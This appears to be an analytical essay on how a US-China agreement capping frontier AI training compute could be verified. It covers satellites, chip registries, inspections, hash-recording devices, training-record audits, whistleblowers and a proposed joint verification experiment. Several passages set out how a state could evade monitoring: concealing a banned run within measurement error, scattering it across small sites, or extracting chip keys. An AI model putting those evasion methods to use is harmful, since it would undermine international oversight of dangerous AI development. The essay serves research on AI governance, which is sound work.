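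Military uses of AI would leave inspectors the least to check. The software that steers a drone may be small enough to run on the drone, and its owner can change it after an inspector leaves. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in weapons. Missiles were easier to check because inspectors could measure them. Under the INF Treaty, they used a neutron detector to tell banned SS-20 missiles from permitted SS-25s that looked the same, according to Fujimoto and Benz (2026) in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. AI has no equivalent measurement that both sides' experts would accept. The Shenzhen understanding on human involvement has the same weakness, because a satellite can detect a missile launch but not whether a person approved it. Udinmwen (2026) reports in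 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

Most proposals therefore concentrate on large-scale computing. Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at RAND, an American research institute, would have companies declare their large groups of chips and what they use them for. Monitors would then have to check four things:

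- The declared work is what the chips really did.
- The declared work obeys the rules.
- The declared data centres are not also doing undeclared work.
- There are no hidden data centres.

A state that wanted to cheat would choose the method that monitors check worst. Baker's 2023 history of nuclear inspections describes, for example, how international inspectors at first concentrated on the sites that states had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb while under inspection, and governments then gave the inspectors wider powers.

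### Why satellites counted silos better than they could count AI

Satellites could check SALT I because they could photograph the missile silos it limited, and a silo had only one purpose. A satellite can also photograph a data centre, but not the work inside, and the same chips can run a bank's software, train a chatbot or help design a weapon. A large new data centre takes long enough to build that it is hard to miss, but a banned training run could start and finish in an existing one without any outward change. The run could be over in 100 days, whereas Washington and Moscow argued about the Krasnoyarsk radar for six years.

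Satellites are still good at finding the largest sites. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, explain that these sites can be recognised by their cooling equipment. A data centre with 10,000 chips of the power of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, draws about 10 megawatts. It can fit on roughly 2,000 square metres, but it needs a row of cooling towers or large water chillers that look out of place on such a small building. With 1,000 chips it can use air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels, and with 100 it fits in a 12-metre container. One automated classifier of satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. The 10-megawatt threshold rests on that single study, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

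Koopmanschap and Barten also conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 such chips. Electricity records could help find these sites if the host country's utilities handed the records over, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw large, steady loads.

The negotiators of SALT I avoided a similar verification problem by limiting launchers instead of warheads. An AI agreement could likewise cap the number or power use of large data centres, regardless of what they run, and ban camouflaging them. Each country could check much of this today without the other's help. But a cap on silos did not harm either economy, whereas a cap on data centres would restrict every commercial service that runs on the same chips.

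### Following the chips

Monitors could also track where the chips are, which only a few companies can make. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. A registry would give each chip an identity at the factory and record every later sale, move and disposal, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 methods on a scale from ready now to speculative, and judged that a registry needs engineering work but no new science.

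The registry would start with a large gap because companies have already sold millions of chips. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest but might leave about a million unaccounted for. Smuggled chips would widen the gap, as would chips made in China's own factories unless Beijing let monitors in.

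A chip can also help prove its location. A trusted server sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip holding the key is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could do this worldwide for less than $1 million over several years. A cheater could defeat the check by extracting the key and putting it in a device near the server.

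*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that American officials check exported chips by live video, with an auditor telling data centre staff where to point the camera. The paper rates this method as relatively established and presents it as a trial for wider AI agreements. China would probably not welcome this, since the export rules exist to keep the country from getting the best chips.

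### Inside the data centre

Inspectors could enter declared sites, count the chips and check their seals. Ansari rates physical inspection as ready now. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that permanent monitoring of everything entering or leaving a site, modelled on arms treaties, would take less than two years to prepare. Baker's rough calculations put the direct cost at or below what states already accept for nuclear inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects nuclear sites in China, as *Local detours on a narrow path* notes, although China, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, chooses which civilian sites to offer. The main limit of inspection is that inspectors cannot tell what a chip is computing by looking at it.

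Many recent AI chips have a protected area that can process private data and produce a signed record of which program it ran, a technique called confidential computing. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a demonstration by the British government's AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. After each had inspected the code, they ran it on private data from more than one organisation, and no one had to reveal its data. Harack thinks this is probably good enough for commercial models but would not rely on it against a determined American or Chinese intelligence service. Ansari notes that researchers have repeatedly broken a comparable protected area in Intel's processors.

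The ideal device for checking a limit on compute would be a tamper-proof counter on each chip that recorded every operation. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and another four years to get them into enough chips. If they had started in early 2026, the features would be widespread between about 2031 and 2034. Beijing and Washington would also each suspect a hidden flaw in counters built into the other's chips.

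Separate recording devices could avoid both the delay and part of the distrust. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes a system that monitors could add to existing data centres:

1. A simple device on the network cables copies the traffic and computes a hash, a short code that changes if any of the data changes but does not reveal the data.
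2. The monitoring country receives only the hashes, and the owner keeps the data.
3. The monitors later pick some hashes at random, and the owner must feed the matching data into a sealed set of computers inside its own building.
4. Those computers confirm that the data match, rerun some of the work and report only whether it broke a rule.

Three small groups of computers, one trusted by the owner, one by the monitors and one by a third party, would each do the last step. Their answers would leave the room only after they had been compared.

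Checking a random sample of records reduces the monitors' work. If an owner had falsified 1 per cent of its records, a sample of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one false record. To catch falsification of 0.1 per cent of the records just as reliably, the monitors would need a sample of about 3,000.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a recorder on the link between a data centre and the outside world, which is easier to guard than thousands of internal cables. The data centre's owner could try to bypass the recorder, for example by sending data by radio. A training run whose data were already inside would also leave little trace on that link.

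Monitors could also check training records. A developer would save copies of its model at regular intervals, along with the data and settings it used between them. The monitors would choose a few intervals, repeat the training and see whether they arrived at the next saved copy. The developer could forge records that pass a partial rerun, and small rounding differences between machines could make genuine records look forged. This method also covers only the runs a developer declares. To find undeclared runs, the monitors would use power meters or other sensors to compare the declared work with what the chips could have done. Ansari rates the method as still needing research, and finds more generally that the methods a treaty would need most are the least mature.

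Some of the missing work has begun. Amodo is building a trial system that records and recomputes the work of a rack of Nvidia chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring equipment and publishes the results, including failures.

### People who know

A secret training run needs engineers, technicians and managers, and any of them might reveal it. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and espionage as three separate layers of checking, because each could expose any kind of violation. None of the three needs new technology. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also lists whistleblower protection among the main mechanisms, and warns that companies' reports about themselves cannot replace outside checks.

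Whether insiders report a violation depends on how many of them know about it and how loyal they are. If 200 people knew about a banned training run and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 87 per cent. With 20 people it would be 18 per cent. These figures are illustrative, and in practice the choices would not be independent, since a government could frighten everyone at once. An engineer who told a foreign power about a secret military project could face prosecution for espionage in either country, so an agreement would have to make such reports legal.

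### A run of 10²⁶ operations

Suppose an agreement required advance approval for any training run above 10²⁶ operations. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 2.9 million days to perform that many, so a developer could finish in 100 days with 29,000 chips. If these were H100s, they would draw about 29 megawatts and make up about 0.14 per cent of Epoch AI's worldwide count. The million or so chips that might stay unaccounted for would be enough for 34 such runs at once.

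| Method | Would it notice an unapproved run? | Ready in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | They would probably find the building if nobody hid it, but not the run | Yes |
| Electricity records | They would show a steady load that might be a factory's | Yes, if utilities cooperate |
| Chip registry | It would show registered chips going missing, but not older chips outside the registry | Not yet, but needs no new science |
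| Inspectors | They would find chips at a site they could enter, but not the run | Yes, once an agreement admits them |
| Recording devices | They could detect the run on chips they monitor | In trials |
| Counters on chips | They could measure the run directly | No |
| Training records | They could expose a false account of a declared run | Research stage |
| Whistleblowers | They might report it anywhere | Yes, but of unknown reliability |

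In 2026, therefore, the two governments could probably find the building but would need luck or an informant to learn about the run. The developer could hide the run most safely in a large data centre it had already declared. If the site had 100,000 chips and the monitors could measure its total computing only to within 10 per cent, the developer could conceal the work of 10,000 chips within the margin of error. Those chips would finish the run in about 290 days.

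Technical progress would make the run easier to hide:

- **Better algorithms.** If developers learned to get the same ability from a third of the computing, they would need only 9,600 chips, drawing just under the 10 megawatts at which satellites become reliable.
- **Newer chips.** Chips that did twice as much work per unit of power would cut the original load from 29 megawatts to 14.5. With the better algorithms as well, it would fall below 5.
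- **Scattered sites.** Ten sites of 2,900 chips would each draw about 3 megawatts. Slow connections make it hard to train one model across distant sites, but Ansari reports that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters between continents over ordinary internet connections. Frontier models are much larger.

Negotiators could respond by lowering the limit, but that would make it harder to check. Existing proposals set it anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. A developer could reach 10²⁴ by running only 290 chips for 100 days, in a building that would look like an ordinary office in satellite images. Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed limit can hold indefinitely. They see verification as a way to monitor the most advanced systems long enough for governments to prepare defences before the same abilities spread.

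If a strict registry tracked every new chip, the search for hidden ones would matter mainly at the start of the agreement, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out. They expect chip production to stay concentrated for some years, while Ansari warns that governments have a shrinking period in which to use that concentration. On either view, a registry that began in 2026 would cover more chips than one that began in 2030.

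### When checking becomes spying

A model is a file, so a faulty or dishonest monitoring device could give a rival the model itself, whereas a missile inspector could learn a good deal about a missile but not take it away. The working draft on low-trust verification allows practically no leaks to the monitoring side. Even a list of data centres is risky, since an enemy could use it to choose which sites to hack or bomb.

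In a 2023 study, Baker argues that governments have managed similar fears before. Nearly all states agreed to disclose their nuclear energy sites, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Scientists also built instruments for warhead inspections that measured radiation, analysed it inside a sealed system and showed the inspector only a pass or a fail. These are good precedents for hiding the details of an object, but they are less reassuring about a computer network, where an undiscovered flaw could leak data for months.

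Monitors also need to keep their tests secret. A test of whether a model can help to make a biological weapon may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer that saw the questions in advance could train its model to pass. Harack proposes a neutral data centre under joint oversight, which would release only the verdict and let neither side read the other's material. Such a centre would need far better protection than commercial confidential computing offers.

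Secrecy also makes disputes harder to settle. A hash might fail to match because someone cheated, or because a cosmic ray changed a bit in a computer's memory. Monitors who see only a pass or a fail cannot tell which. The working draft therefore calls for agreed steps that would disclose more each time doubt remained. Without them, an accidental fault could start an argument like the one over legal Soviet tests that looked too large.

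### A joint verification experiment for AI

Both Amodo and *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* cite the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment as a precedent. Chinese and Western scholars have also discussed joint work. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues discuss how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust. They group the methods by whether they rely on oversight, proofs or infrastructure, and say that all need more research and testing.

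The two governments could base an experiment on the trials already under way. They would put a small group of American-designed chips and a small group of Chinese-designed chips in a third country, because a recorder that works on Nvidia's chips may fail on others. Each side would supply its own recording and checking equipment, and a third party would supply another set. Each side could also build several copies of its devices and let the other choose one to install and another to take apart, so anyone who planted a hidden flaw would risk being caught. The chips would run a public model on public data, so a leak would not expose a secret model.

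The sides would then take turns playing the cheater. The side operating the chips would run declared work on 100 days and add a banned task on 50 of them, chosen at random. The other side would have to identify those days.

False alarms would matter as much as detections. Suppose monitors caught 90 per cent of banned tasks but also raised an alarm in 10 per cent of the checks where no banned task was running. If an agreement involved 1,000 checks and only one violation, the monitors would probably catch the violation but would also raise about 100 false alarms. Neither government could act on alarms that unreliable, so engineers would have to bring the false-alarm rate far below 1 per cent or find a second test to confirm each alarm.

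Each side would learn how well the equipment worked on both kinds of chip and how hard it was to cheat. The way the other team hid its work would also reveal some of its skill in computer attacks, and its objections would reveal what it most wanted to protect. Measurements of a chip's computing per unit of power would help outsiders estimate the output of real data centres. China would probably give away more than the United States through these measurements, because American chips are sold in many countries and outsiders have already studied them closely. In 1996 a Chinese institute refused a joint seismic study for a similar reason.

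Publishing the test results would also be a problem. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that research on verification could serve as a guide for evaders. But if the two governments kept the failures secret, their own legislatures and other countries would have less reason to believe the successes. The governments could publish the overall detection and false-alarm rates but withhold the methods that beat the equipment until engineers had fixed the weakness.

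The experiment would cost little compared with the AI industry, and it would replace some guesses about readiness with measurements. But its results would go out of date with each new generation of chips and training methods, unlike the rock measurements from 1988, so engineers would have to repeat it. The engineers in 1988 also had an agreed limit to check. Washington and Beijing have not agreed on one for AI, so engineers would have to guess how accurate their instruments need to be.
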